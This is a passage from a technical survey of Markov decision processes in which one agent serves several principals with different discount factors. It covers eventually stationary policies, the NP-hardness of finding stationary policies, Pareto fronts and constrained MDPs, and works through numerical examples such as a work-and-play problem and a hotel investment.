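5. If some state still has more than one action, repeat the procedure with principal 2 in place of principal 1, using only the remaining actions. Continue with principal 3 and so on, until each state has one action or there are no principals left.
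6. Choose any of the remaining actions in each state as the long-run policy, and plan the steps before it starts by working backwards.

The inequality in the fourth stage compares the smallest loss that a wrong action can cause principal 1 with the most that all the other principals could gain from it. At step n, an action that is wrong for principal 1 reduces this principal's part of the sum by at least γ₁ⁿL. Principal k can gain at most γₖⁿDₖ, because Dₖ is the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes for that principal. Dividing by γ₁ⁿ gives the inequality. The left side is constant and the right side shrinks toward zero, so the inequality eventually holds, and once it does, it holds at every later step.

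If several actions are optimal for principal 1, choosing among them makes no difference to this principal as long as the agent never takes any other action. The choice then affects only the less patient principals, of whom principal 2 is the most patient.

### The work-and-play problem, step by step

For Principal 1, the patient one, work is the only optimal action. Playing once before working reduces this principal's return from 3.00 to 2.70, so L = 0.30.

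The impatient principal gets 1.00 if the agent plays forever and nothing if it works forever, so D₂ = 1.00. The agent therefore needs the first n for which 0.30 > (5/9)ⁿ. The right side is 1, 0.556, 0.309 and 0.171 at steps 0, 1, 2 and 3, so under every optimal policy the agent must work from step 3 on.

No ties remain, so only steps 0, 1 and 2 are left to plan. Working from step 3 on contributes 0.9³ × 3.00 = 2.187 to the summed criterion. The backward calculation starts from this number and adds the larger contribution at each step:

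| Step | Play contributes | Work contributes | Best action | Total from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.243 | Work | 2.430 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.270 | Work | 2.700 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | Play | 3.200 |

The agent plays once and then works, although the bound allows up to three steps of play. The bound is conservative because it is based on comparing the loss from one wrong action with the most the impatient principal could ever gain, which is 1.00. A single step of play gives this principal only 0.50.

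With several states, the backward calculation needs one total for each state and step. For every action, the agent adds the immediate contribution to the average of the totals for the possible next states, then keeps the action with the highest result. It does not have to follow separate histories, so the work grows linearly with the number of early steps, not exponentially. Bahmani and colleagues use essentially the same scheme and analyse its running time.

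### Why the most patient principal decides the long run

As the impatient principal's relative weight falls, that principal must gain more to justify a loss to the patient one. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the gain must be at least 1.8 times the patient principal's loss at step 1 and more than 127,000 times the loss at step 20. In a finite model, gains are bounded and the smallest loss is above zero, so eventually no gain is large enough.

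How soon this happens depends mostly on how far apart the factors are. If the impatient principal's factor is 0.89 instead of 0.5, the patient principal still decides the long run, but the best plan has 46 steps of play before work begins, and the bound is step 244.

Suppose the agent can also work with music on, which gives the patient principal the same 0.3 as working in silence and gives the impatient principal 0.1. Both kinds of work are optimal for the patient principal, so the algorithm breaks the tie using the impatient principal's preference. The agent therefore plays once and then works with music on forever.

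Now suppose the music slows the work slightly, so that the patient principal gets 0.299. The smallest loss falls from 0.30 to 0.001, and the bound rises from step 3 to step 12. The best plan is to play at step 0, work with music from step 1 to step 7, and work in silence from step 8 on. At every step of silent work, the impatient principal gets 0.1 less so that the patient one can get 0.001 more.

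The two long-run policies give almost the same sum. Leaving the music on forever would reduce it by less than 0.004, because all the steps affected are far in the future. Maximising the sum therefore strictly requires giving priority to the most patient principal, but this priority often changes the sum very little. An agent that has to estimate the rewards from experience could easily mistake the near-tie for an exact tie. It would then behave differently in the long run but score almost the same.

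Carmon shows that two stationary policies can tie at only finitely many discount factors up to any fixed limit below 1, unless they are equally good under every discount factor. Reducing γ₁ by a tiny amount can therefore remove a tie and let the algorithm stop after the first round. However, the smallest loss then becomes tiny as well, and the number of early steps to plan grows without limit as the reduction shrinks.

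### A principal who cares only about the average

Even the most patient principal must discount the future a little. Feinberg and Shwartz contrast sums of discounted rewards with criteria that combine a discounted return and a long-run average. An optimal policy may not exist for these combined criteria.

In the work-and-play problem, suppose the patient principal cares only about the average reward per step over the infinite future. If the agent plays for a while and then works forever, this average is 0.3 however long the play lasts. Each extra step of play brings the impatient principal's return closer to 1.00, so the total rises towards 1.30 without reaching it, and there is no best time to stop. But if the agent never stops playing, the patient principal's average is zero and the total drops to 1.00.

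A discount factor below 1 prevents this, because the patient principal then loses something with each further step of play. Feinberg and Shwartz suggest modelling a long-term goal with a factor close to 1, so that an optimal policy still exists.

### Infinite models

Many infinite models also have an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the step number, but it may never become stationary. Carmon attributes this to the lack of a smallest loss. With infinitely many states or actions, the losses from wrong actions can get arbitrarily close to zero, so there may be no step at which the inequality holds.

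For example, suppose there is an infinite row of rooms. The agent starts in one of them, cannot leave, and chooses between work and play at every step. The reward for play is 0.5 in every room. The reward for work is 0.3 in the first room, 0.03 in the second, 0.003 in the third and so on. The best plan is to play for one step in the first room, five in the second, nine in the third and thirteen in the fourth, and then work forever. The policy for each room is eventually stationary, but there is no step after which the policies for all the rooms are stationary.

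The same limitation applies to a related problem with one principal and one discount factor. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) considers an agent whose sensitivity to risk shrinks by the discount factor at every step, so its criterion approaches an ordinary expected return. An optimal policy that is eventually stationary exists when the state space is finite, but may not exist when it is infinite.

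### Discount functions that are not exponential

So far, each principal's weight on step n has been a power γⁿ. Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, extend the result to a single reward function with the weights

f(n) = c₁β₁ⁿ + c₂β₂ⁿ + c₃β₃ⁿ + …,

where the factors β₁ > β₂ > β₃ > … lie between 0 and 1 and the sum may have infinitely many terms. The terms must also add up to a finite total when each is counted as positive, at least from some step on. The literature calls such functions exponentially representable, as in the title of the journal version, *Markov decision processes with exponentially representable discounting* (2009).

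A principal with this kind of discounting is equivalent to a group of principals who have proportional reward functions and different discount factors. The group may be infinite, but in a model with S states the algorithm needs at most 2S − 1 rounds of breaking ties. If two stationary policies have equal values for 2S − 1 different discount factors, they have equal values for every discount factor, so any policies still tied after those rounds are equally good for the rest of the group.

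The class does not include hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human preferences in which people become more patient about delays further in the future. An exponentially representable function eventually behaves like a single power βⁿ, while a hyperbolic function falls more slowly than any such power. Carmon and Shwartz show that, outside their class, the method cannot produce a finite bound for every model.

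With some discount functions, no optimal policy is eventually stationary. Carmon and Shwartz use the weights 0.45ⁿ, doubled at steps 0, 6, 12 and so on. These weights fall at every step, like those of an ordinary discount factor. The agent repeatedly chooses between a short loop, which takes two steps and gives a reward of 3 at the start, and a long loop, which takes four steps and gives a reward of 4 at the start. Always taking the short loop is worth 6.79, and always taking the long one is worth 8.17. Alternating between them, starting with the long one, is worth 8.19, because the larger reward always comes at a step with double weight.

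Suppose an eventually stationary policy were optimal. The agent would eventually repeat one loop, and would soon start it at a step divisible by six. From that step on, the weights are the same as those from the beginning, multiplied by a constant. Repeating that loop would then have to be optimal from the beginning as well, but alternating between the two loops is better than repeating either one.

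The most patient principal does not always determine the agent's long-run behaviour. Carmon gives a counterexample to the conjecture that they do whenever their weights always lie above the other principals' weights, with powers of fixed factors separating the two. The example has two principals and two states, "down" and "up". In "down", the agent can stay, which gives the first principal 6 per step, or move to "up", which gives nothing at that step. The agent then remains in "up" forever, where the first principal gets 8 per step and the second gets 100. The first principal's weights are the average of 0.75ⁿ and 0.25ⁿ, and the second principal's are 0.25ⁿ.

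For the 0.75ⁿ part of the first principal's weights, staying forever and moving immediately are both worth 12. For the 0.25ⁿ part, staying is worth 4 and moving about 1.33. The first principal therefore prefers to stay at every step, and its loss from moving shrinks in proportion to 0.25ⁿ. The second principal's gain from moving is about 33.3 at step 0 and shrinks at the same rate, so it is more than twelve times the first principal's loss at every step. The best policy is therefore to move up at once.

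The slowly shrinking part of the first principal's weights doesn't help choose between the two actions here, because both score the same under it. Carmon and Shwartz restore the priority by requiring every factor in the more patient principal's discount function to be larger than every factor in the less patient one's. The counterexample violates this condition because 0.25 appears in both.

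## Bahmani and colleagues: social welfare and the cost of simple policies

Bahmani and colleagues study an agent that serves several principals and maximises the unweighted sum of their returns. They conclude that restricting the agent to stationary policies is a poor trade-off, even though these are easier to store and explain than policies that need a step counter. The restriction can reduce the total, and the best stationary policy can be much harder to find than the best time-dependent one.

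### The hotel example

Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million per year. They can expand it once. In the year of the expansion each of them loses $1 million instead of earning anything, and in every later year each earns $6 million. Alice has a discount factor of 2/3 and Bob one of 1/3. Their returns, in millions of dollars, depend on how long they wait:

| Years before investing | Alice | Bob | Total |
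|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

In the work-and-play problem, the principals want different things. Alice and Bob receive the same money every year, so their conflict comes only from their difference in patience.

Waiting one more year gains 4 this year (earning 3 instead of losing 1) and loses 7 next year (losing 1 instead of earning 6). Everything after that is the same. For a principal with discount factor λ, the extra year is worth 4 − 7λ, which is positive if λ is below 4/7 (about 0.57) and negative if λ is above it. Alice would invest at once and Bob would never invest. No single discount factor makes a two-year wait the only best plan.

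In the first year of waiting, Alice loses 0.67 and Bob gains 1.67, so the total rises by 1.00. In the second, Alice loses 0.44 and Bob gains 0.56, so the total rises by 0.11. In the third, Alice would lose 0.30 and Bob would gain only 0.19, so the agent should invest after two years. The best waiting time is sensitive to the discount factors. If Alice's were 0.6, the agent should wait four years, and if Bob's were 0.5, it should not wait at all.

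An agent that re-plans every year with the original weights always decides to wait two more years, so it never invests, and the total is 13.50.

### What randomising adds

A deterministic stationary policy can only invest immediately, for a total of 13.00, or never, for 13.50. A randomised one can invest with the same probability every year until the expansion happens. If that probability is 1/4, Alice's expected return is 10.00 and Bob's is 3.67, which add up to the 13.67 that Bahmani and colleagues report. Their text gives 1/4 as the probability of staying, which must be a slip, because investing with probability 3/4 would yield a total of 13.25, less than never investing. The best probability of investing is about 19%, which yields 13.68, still 0.44 below the total for waiting exactly two years.

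Randomising helps here, although it only did harm in the work-and-play problem. The expansion is permanent, unlike a choice between work and play, so tossing a coin every year to decide whether to invest amounts to choosing the investment date at random. Every date except the first is better than never investing, so a random date is better on average too, but it can fall in the first year or very late.

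The same ranking of policies was already known for a related criterion, the weighted sum of a discounted return and a long-run average. According to *A Weighted Markov Decision Process*, randomised stationary policies can outperform deterministic ones under this criterion, and non-stationary policies can outperform both.

### Why the best stationary policy is hard to find

In an ordinary MDP, an algorithm can find the best stationary policy in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Bahmani and colleagues prove that with two discount factors, even deciding whether some stationary policy reaches a given total is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for this would also solve a large class of other problems, including many in scheduling and circuit design, for which nobody has found such an algorithm. Most computer scientists believe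 that none exists.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a problem known to be NP-hard. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. Bahmani and colleagues convert any such formula into an MDP with two principals who receive identical rewards but have discount factors of 0.54 and 0.4.

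The MDP has a state for each variable, each clause and each literal, where a literal is a variable or its negation, such as x or not-x. It works as follows:

1. At step 0, chance sends the agent to one of the variables or clauses, all with the same probability.
2. From a variable x, the agent chooses between the literals x and not-x and arrives there at step 2.
3. From a clause, the agent chooses one of the clause's three literals. This route contains an extra state, so the agent arrives at step 3.
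4. At the literal, the agent chooses between two actions that could be called investing and borrowing. Investing gives each principal −1 now and +1 at every later step. Borrowing gives +1 now and −1 at every later step.

Investing is good for the patient principal and bad for the impatient one. The factors are chosen so that the impatient principal's loss is slightly larger at step 2, and the patient principal's gain is slightly larger at step 3:

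| Action at the literal | Total if taken at step 2 | Total if taken at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | −0.0026 | +0.0061 |
| Borrow | +0.0026 | −0.0061 |

An agent with a step counter can borrow at step 2 and invest at step 3, whatever the formula is.

A stationary policy follows the same rule at a literal no matter when the agent arrives. To match the agent with the counter, it must borrow at one or both of each variable's literals and invest at one or more literals in each clause. If we call a literal true when the policy invests there and false when it borrows, the first requirement means that x and not-x are never both true, and the second means that every clause contains a true literal. A stationary policy can therefore match the agent with the counter exactly when the formula can be made true. Randomising does not help, because any chance of taking the wrong action lowers the total.

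The paper illustrates the construction with the clauses "x or not-y or z", "not-x or not-y or z" and "not-x or y or not-z". All three are true if x and y are both false. The matching policy invests at not-x and not-y and borrows at x and y.

The proof works only if the threshold is the total that the agent with the counter achieves. The paper's appendix uses this threshold, but the proof sketch in the main text uses zero. Zero is too low because a stationary policy can always reach it, even if the formula cannot be made true.

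Bahmani and colleagues say that the problem is also NP-hard when one principal's gain is always the other's loss, although they do not give the rewards and discount factors for that case. The theorem concerns the hardest instances and an exact threshold, so some method might still find a good stationary policy for most problems that arise in practice.

### Planning with a counter in polynomial time

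Their algorithm for time-dependent policies begins like that of Feinberg and Shwartz, by finding the long-run policy. It then works out how much each principal would gain or lose if the agent took some other action once and returned to the long-run policy afterwards. For principal i, this difference is

Δᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γᵢ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s),

where Vᵢ is principal i's value under the long-run policy. At step t, the difference counts for γᵢᵗ times as much. The total for any policy is the total for the long-run policy plus the expected sum of all these discounted differences, so the agent only has to decide when a departure from the long-run policy is worthwhile.

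In the hotel example, the long-run policy is to invest, which is worth 11 + 2 = 13. Staying for the first year adds 1.00 and staying for the second adds 0.11, so the best total is 14.11. (The paper's appendix rounds this carelessly to 14.2.)

The algorithm plans one more step at a time until no departure can raise the total. At each step, it checks the sum of a departure's effects on the most patient principal alone, on the two most patient, and so on up to all of them. Checking only the total is not enough. Suppose an action takes 1 from the most patient principal, gives 3 to the next and takes 4 from the least patient. The total falls by 2 at first, but the loss of 4 may shrink so quickly that the same action raises the total one step later. Bahmani and colleagues prove that once none of the sums is positive for any state and action, none will be positive at any later step.

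This rule can stop much earlier than the bound in Carmon's account of the 1994 algorithm. In the work-and-play problem, it stops at step 1, while the bound is step 3. When the impatient principal's discount factor is 0.89 instead of 0.5, it stops at step 46, while the bound is step 244. In both cases, it stops exactly when the best plan switches from play to work.

The number of steps the algorithm has to plan depends on two ratios. The first is the ratio of what the less patient principals can gain from a departure to what the more patient one loses. It can be enormous, but each step divides it by at least γᵢ/γᵢ₊₁, the ratio of two neighbouring discount factors, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the first ratio. The closer γᵢ/γᵢ₊₁ is to 1, the less progress each step makes and the more steps the algorithm has to plan.

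### When two discount factors nearly coincide

To guarantee polynomial time, Bahmani and colleagues assume that the discount factors are "reasonably spaced". For every pair of neighbours, the number

1/(γᵢ/γᵢ₊₁ − 1)

must be no larger than some polynomial in the size of the problem. For factors of 0.9 and 0.5 this number is 1.25, and for 0.9 and 0.89 it is 89. If all factors are rounded to three decimal places, it cannot exceed 998. But the size of a problem is the amount of space needed to write it down, and a few more decimal places can make the number millions of times larger.

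The paper's appendix contains a family of examples in which this happens. With discount factors of about 0.5263 and 0.5238, the algorithm has to plan about 760 steps. With 0.50251 and 0.50249, it has to plan about 120,000. When the factors differ by only 0.00000025, it has to plan about 16.6 million. The paper gives about 166 million for this last case, which is ten times too large. Principals with exactly the same factor cause no difficulty, because they count as one.

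These examples are more of a problem for the theorem than for a designer. With factors near 0.52, a reward at step 760 is discounted to less than 10^-200 of its original value, so a bad choice there would make no noticeable difference. Treating two very close factors as equal also loses little value when neither is very close to 1. In the work-and-play problem with factors of 0.9 and 0.89, an agent that uses 0.9 for both principals plays forever, which is worth 4.545 under the real factors, compared with 4.548 for the best plan.

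With the spacing condition, deciding whether the best total is at least zero is P-complete, making it among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. This is already true with a single principal, so by this measure additional principals do not make planning harder. The hard examples for stationary policies use well-spaced discount factors, 0.54 and 0.4, so their difficulty comes entirely from the rule that the policy may not count steps.

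### The experiments

Bahmani and colleagues tested their algorithm on randomly generated MDPs with two actions per state, in Python on a desktop computer with about 8 GB of memory. They gave the algorithm all rewards and transition probabilities in advance, so it was planning rather than learning.

| What varied | Range | Principals | States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 2 to 2,000 | 2 | Varied | Time grew linearly |
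| Number of states | 3 to 100,000 | 6 | Varied | Feasible, leaving out the time to find the long-run policy |
| Number of principals | 2 to 101 | Varied | 30 | Time grew polynomially |
| Ratio of the two discount factors | 1.32 to 16 | 2 | 30 | Time fell from about 0.3 to 0.01 seconds |

For the largest problems, finding the long-run policy took most of the time, and the main plot excludes that time. Bahmani and colleagues used value iteration for this stage, a standard method that repeatedly applies the Bellman equation, and it converged slowly here. The bottleneck was therefore solving ordinary MDPs with one discount factor each, so any improvement in standard solvers would speed up this stage too.

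The test of different ratios barely covers the difficult cases, where the discount factors are close together. The paper describes a ratio of 1.32 as "almost identical patience", but this is the ratio of 0.9 to 0.68. The test with up to 101 principals is more demanding in this respect, because their factors were evenly spaced between 0.99 and 0.05 and the closest neighbours had a ratio of about 1.01.

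All the experiments measured running time. None measured how much welfare the principals would lose if the agent used a stationary policy, which a designer would need to know to judge the trade-off. The four worked examples in the appendix offer a little evidence. Only the hotel example clearly requires a counter. In two of the others, the long-run policy is optimal from the start. In the third, a different first action raises the total from 117.64 to 122.33, but the agent never returns to its first state on the path given, so a stationary policy could take the same path.

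### What is new since 1994

The paper's reference list does not include *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, although the criterion is the same. The 1994 paper had already shown that the best stationary policy can be suboptimal in finite problems, that some deterministic, eventually stationary policy is optimal, and how to compute one. In their handbook chapter, Feinberg and Shwartz credit Feinberg with proving part of this in 1982, namely that for mixtures of criteria, some deterministic time-dependent policy does at least as well as any given policy.

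Bahmani and colleagues claim to present the first formal study of cooperative stochastic games with different time preferences. The claim depends on the word "cooperative", because Feinberg and Shwartz describe earlier work by Filar and Vrieze on a game between two opponents whose objective combines two discounted costs with different factors. When a single agent makes all the decisions, as it does here, the cooperative game is the MDP solved in the 1994 paper.

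The paper cites *Multi-objective discounted reward verification in graphs and MDPs* (Chatterjee, Forejt and Wojtczak, 2013) but describes its discount factors as the same for all agents at each step. In fact, one of its two main models has a separate discount factor for each objective. Chatterjee and colleagues ask whether a policy can achieve a given value for every objective at once, and they too find that policies that eventually stop using memory are enough.

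The proof that stationary policies are hard to optimise appears to be the most important new result. Earlier work showed only that stationary policies could be worse, which a designer might have accepted in exchange for an easier problem, so the proof changes the case for using a counter. The stopping rule, the spacing condition and the experiments are also useful. Carmon mentions that the 1994 paper discusses the computational complexity of its algorithm, so some of the running-time analysis may have a precedent.

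### Whose dollars count

Bahmani and colleagues measure social welfare by the sum of the principals' returns, without arguing for this choice. A designer can build any other weights into the rewards, but the paper gives no guidance on choosing them. The sum is meaningful only if the principals' returns are in comparable units.

In the hotel example, $3 million a year forever is worth $9 million to Alice and $4.5 million to Bob, only because Alice is more patient. Equal weights look natural because both returns are in dollars, but one could argue that a constant income should count equally for both principals. Each return is then multiplied by 1 − γᵢ, and the best plan is to wait three years instead of two. Another option is to rescale each principal's returns so that the worst possible return is 0 and the best is 1, which makes waiting one year and waiting two years equally good. More generally,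 the best wait is two years under equal weights, and each doubling of Bob's weight relative to Alice's adds a year.

The sum also doesn't reflect how the total is divided between the principals. Waiting two years gives Alice 1.11 less than her favourite plan and Bob 0.28 less than his. Bahmani and colleagues list fair resource allocation among their motivations, but under their criterion any loss to one principal is justified by a slightly larger gain to another.

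## Pareto fronts and guarantees when discount factors differ

A designer who has no good way to set the weights in a weighted sum of the principals' returns can compute all the efficient trade-offs and let the principals choose among them, or maximise one principal's return while guaranteeing the others a minimum. Both methods still work when discount factors differ, but the resulting policies usually depend on the step number, and some of them randomise.

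### The front of the work-and-play problem

Playing at step t, counting from 0, gives the impatient principal 0.5 × 0.5ᵗ and costs the patient one 0.3 × 0.9ᵗ. Each unit of gain for the impatient principal therefore costs the patient one 0.6 × 1.8ᵗ, which is 0.60 at the first step, 1.08 at the second and 1.94 at the third. Early play is the cheapest way to please the impatient principal, so an efficient plan puts all its play at the start. Playing for k steps and then working forever is worth

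(1 − 0.5ᵏ, 3 × 0.9ᵏ),

with the impatient principal's value first. This gives the corners (0, 3), (0.5, 2.7), (0.75, 2.43), (0.875, 2.19) and so on toward (1, 0). The front is a straight line between neighbouring corners, and the agent can reach any point on that line by randomising the last step of play.

Stationary policies reach only the straight line from (0, 3) to (1, 0). The front is above this line except at the two ends. The gap is widest where the impatient principal gets 0.875. At that point, the patient principal gets 2.19 on the front but only 0.375 from a stationary policy.

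The front has infinitely many corners. In problems with long-run average costs, by contrast, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds that the achievable vectors form a polytope, which has only finitely many. On this front, the corners crowd together near (1, 0), where the front is almost vertical. Compared with playing forever, playing for ten steps before starting work gives the patient principal 1.05 more and the impatient one only 0.001 less. Playing forever is Pareto optimal only because it gives the impatient principal that extra 0.001.

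In their handbook chapter, Feinberg and Shwartz describe a formulation by Hernández-Lerma and Romera that removes this curvature. The designer chooses the starting-state distribution together with the policy, and the policy must keep that distribution the same at every step. Principal i's expected reward per step is then a constant cᵢ, and the return is cᵢ/(1 − γᵢ). The discount factors only change the scale of each return, so the problem reduces to one with average rewards. But the condition also rules out any gain from timing, which leaves only the straight line in the work-and-play problem.

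A learning algorithm could make the same mistake without any such assumption. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* aims only for "Pareto-stationary" policies, which are, roughly, those where no small change to the policy's parameters improves every objective. (The term is unrelated to stationary policies.) If the probability of playing is the only parameter, every value of it is Pareto-stationary, because any change helps one principal and hurts the other. This includes tossing a fair coin at every step, although playing once and then working dominates it. A learner whose policy network sees only the state could therefore mistake the straight line for the front.

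### The price of a guarantee

Suppose the agent must give the impatient principal an expected return of at least 0.25 and should otherwise do its best for the patient one. The cost depends heavily on the kind of policy it may use:

| Kind of policy | Best policy | Patient principal gets | Cost to the patient principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-dependent, may randomise | Toss a fair coin between play and work at the first step, then work | 2.85 | 0.15 |
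| Time-dependent, deterministic | Work, play once at the second step, then work | 2.73 | 0.27 |
| Stationary, may randomise | Play with a probability of 25% at every step | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Stationary, deterministic | Play forever | 0.00 | 3.00 |

The coin toss meets the guarantee only on average, since the impatient principal gets 0.50 half the time and nothing otherwise. The deterministic plan in the second row gives the impatient principal exactly 0.25 every time, but it gives the patient principal 0.12 less than the coin toss does. If the agent will run only once, the certainty may well be worth that loss.

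No weighted sum makes the policy in the first row the only optimal one. With a weight of 0.6 on the impatient principal and 1 on the patient one, playing and working at the first step are equally good, and so is every random choice between them. With any other weights, one of the two is better than tossing the coin.

### Constrained MDPs

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises one return subject to limits on others. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), an introduction to the subject, assumes a common discount factor for simplicity. In that case, the designer can treat the occupancy measure as the unknown and find the best policy by solving a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

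With two discount factors, the programme must constrain the two occupancy measures to come from the same policy. Otherwise, a solution could assign all of the impatient principal's discounted time to play and all of the patient principal's to work, for a value of (1, 3), which no policy can achieve.

One solution is to keep the steps separate. Let xₜ(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. These probabilities contain no discounting, so they are the same for every principal. The linear programme is then to maximise

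Σ γ₁ᵗ xₜ(s, a) r₁(s, a)

subject to

Σ γᵢᵗ xₜ(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) ≥ dᵢ for every other principal i,

where the sums run over all steps, states and actions, and dᵢ is the guaranteed minimum. The probabilities must also be consistent from one step to the next. The total of xₜ₊₁(s′, a) over all actions must equal the probability of arriving in s′ from step t, which is the sum of xₜ(s, a)P(s′ | s, a). At step 0, the totals must match the probabilities of the starting states. To keep the programme finite, the designer can fix the policy after some step and add its value to each sum.

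In the work-and-play problem, suppose the agent plans three steps and then works forever. If x₀, x₁ and x₂ are the probabilities of playing at those steps, the programme maximises

3 − 0.3x₀ − 0.27x₁ − 0.243x₂

subject to

0.5x₀ + 0.25x₁ + 0.125x₂ ≥ d.

For d = 0.25, the solution is x₀ = 0.5, the coin toss in the table. For d = 0.6, the agent plays at the first step and with 40% probability at the second, which leaves the patient principal 2.59. For d = 0.9, there is no three-step solution because three steps of play are worth only 0.875, so the agent must plan a fourth. The closer a guarantee is to the most a principal could get, the more steps the programme needs.

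Feinberg and Shwartz studied constrained problems of this kind in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995). Their main result is that if any policy satisfies the constraints, some optimal policy is stationary and deterministic from some step on. Before that step the policy may randomise, but randomising adds at most as many actions as there are constraints. If the only constraint is one guarantee, the agent needs at most one random choice, between two actions in one state at one step. With two guarantees, it needs at most two such choices, or one random choice among three actions. The paper also gives a linear programme for approximate solutions.

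The bound comes from counting the positive variables in the finite linear programme. If a linear programme has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive variables than constraints. This programme has one consistency constraint for each combination of state and step, plus one constraint for each guarantee. Each combination the agent can reach uses at least one positive variable, because the agent must act there. The total number of extra actions is therefore at most the number of guarantees.

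The policies in the 1995 paper randomise only a limited number of times along any path, which was new even for problems with a single discount factor. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that such a problem has an optimal stationary policy with at most one extra action per constraint, but a stationary policy that randomises in some state does so on every visit, possibly infinitely often.

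Guarantees can also prevent the most patient principal from determining what the agent does in the long run. If the impatient principal is guaranteed 1.00, the agent has to play forever, but with any lower guarantee, the best policy is for the agent to eventually switch to working forever.

### One guarantee and two discount factors

*Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999), also by Feinberg and Shwartz, gives an algorithm that solves the simplest case exactly. In this case, the agent minimises one discounted cost while keeping a second cost, which has its own discount factor, below a limit.

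A single guarantee is easier to handle than several because the designer can search for one weight that enforces it. For each trial weight, the designer maximises the summed criterion and checks how much the guaranteed principal gets. The designer must raise the weight if that principal gets too little and can lower it if the principal gets more than enough. With a guarantee of 0.25 in the work-and-play problem, any weight below 0.6 gives the impatient principal nothing, and any weight slightly above 0.6 gives 0.50. The search therefore converges to 0.6, where the two plans tie.

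At this weight, the designer has one plan that gives the principal less than the guarantee and another that gives more. If the two plans differ in several decisions, the designer can switch those decisions one at a time until the first plan becomes the second. Every intermediate plan has the same weighted sum, and one of the switches raises the principal's return from below the guarantee to at least the guarantee. Randomising that one decision with the right probability meets the guarantee exactly.

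### Integer programmes for stationary policies

The linear programme needs a separate set of variables for every step, and its solution may require randomisation. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, avoid both by searching only for stationary deterministic policies. They formulate the search as a mixed integer programme, a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers.

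Integer variables solve the problem of matching the occupancy measures. The variable Δ(s, a) is 1 if the policy takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise, and the variables for each state must add up to 1. Each principal has a separate occupancy measure, which cannot assign any time to an action whose Δ is 0. Since only one action is permitted in each state, all the measures must describe the same policy. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses a condition of this form to add guarantees with their own discount factors to a planning problem. The method does not work for policies that randomise, because if two actions were permitted in a state, the measures could split the time between them differently.

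Dolgov and Durfee describe their method as the first computationally feasible algorithm for finding such policies. It is also useful with a single discount factor, because earlier methods for constrained problems could find only randomised policies. For a related problem with undiscounted total rewards, *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs (Technical Report)* (2019) uses integer programmes to approximate Pareto fronts in models with tens of thousands of states. This is encouraging, but speed is not guaranteed. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* shows that finding the best stationary policy under constraints is NP-hard when there are several discount factors, and that finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard even with a single factor. Bahmani and colleagues later showed that the problem with several factors is hard even without constraints.

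The more serious drawback is that the restriction can lose value. In the work-and-play problem, the only stationary deterministic policies are to work forever and to play forever. Guaranteeing the impatient principal any value at all therefore forces the agent to play forever, which leaves the patient principal with nothing.

Adding a short step counter to the state removes most of this loss. If the state records whether the first step is over, the integer programme can include a policy that plays once and then works, and the patient principal loses 0.30 instead of 3.00 under a guarantee of 0.25. If the state also distinguishes the second step from later ones, the agent can work first and play second, which reduces the loss to 0.27. Each additional counter value adds another copy of every state, so a designer can extend the counter as long as the programme remains solvable.

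### Which values are achievable

Pareto fronts and guarantees both depend on which values are achievable. Chatterjee and colleagues study this question for discount factors that may depend on the objective, the current state, or both.

If the factor depends only on the state, all objectives lose value at the same rate, and the problem reduces to one with undiscounted total rewards, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If each objective has its own factor, the agent may need both memory and randomisation. For example, it needs both to achieve the point (0.25, 2.85), which no stationary policy and no deterministic policy can achieve. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that this version is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always reaches the right answer, but decidability does not limit how long the algorithm takes.

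For factors that depend on both, the results cover problems with deterministic transitions and policies. If every factor has the form 1/n, such as 1/2 or 1/3, finite memory is enough and the problem is in PSPACE, so an algorithm can solve it with a polynomial amount of storage but may need exponential time. With other factors, the agent may need infinite memory.

The work-and-play problem shows why it matters whether a discount factor has the form 1/n. Suppose the agent must give the impatient principal, whose discount factor is 1/2, exactly 1/3 without randomising. After each step, the agent updates the remaining target by subtracting the reward it has just given and dividing by the discount factor. If it works at the first step, the remaining target becomes (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. If it then plays, the remaining target becomes (2/3 − 1/2)/(1/2) = 1/3 again. The agent can therefore meet the original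 target by alternating between work and play, and it only has to remember which comes next. Dividing by 1/2 means multiplying by 2, which never makes a fraction's denominator larger. The patient principal's discount factor is 9/10, so a remaining target of 1 can become 10/9, then 100/81, and so on. The denominators can grow without limit, and the agent may have to track a new number at every step.

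### Choosing a point and keeping to it

Someone still has to choose a point once the whole front is available. The slopes show how much of one principal's return must be given up to increase the other's, but not whether the trade is worthwhile. For instance, choosing (0.5, 2.7) makes sense if a unit of the impatient principal's return is worth between 0.6 and 1.08 units of the patient principal's. The principals therefore still have to decide how to weight their returns, but this may be easier to discuss when they can see what each of them would get.

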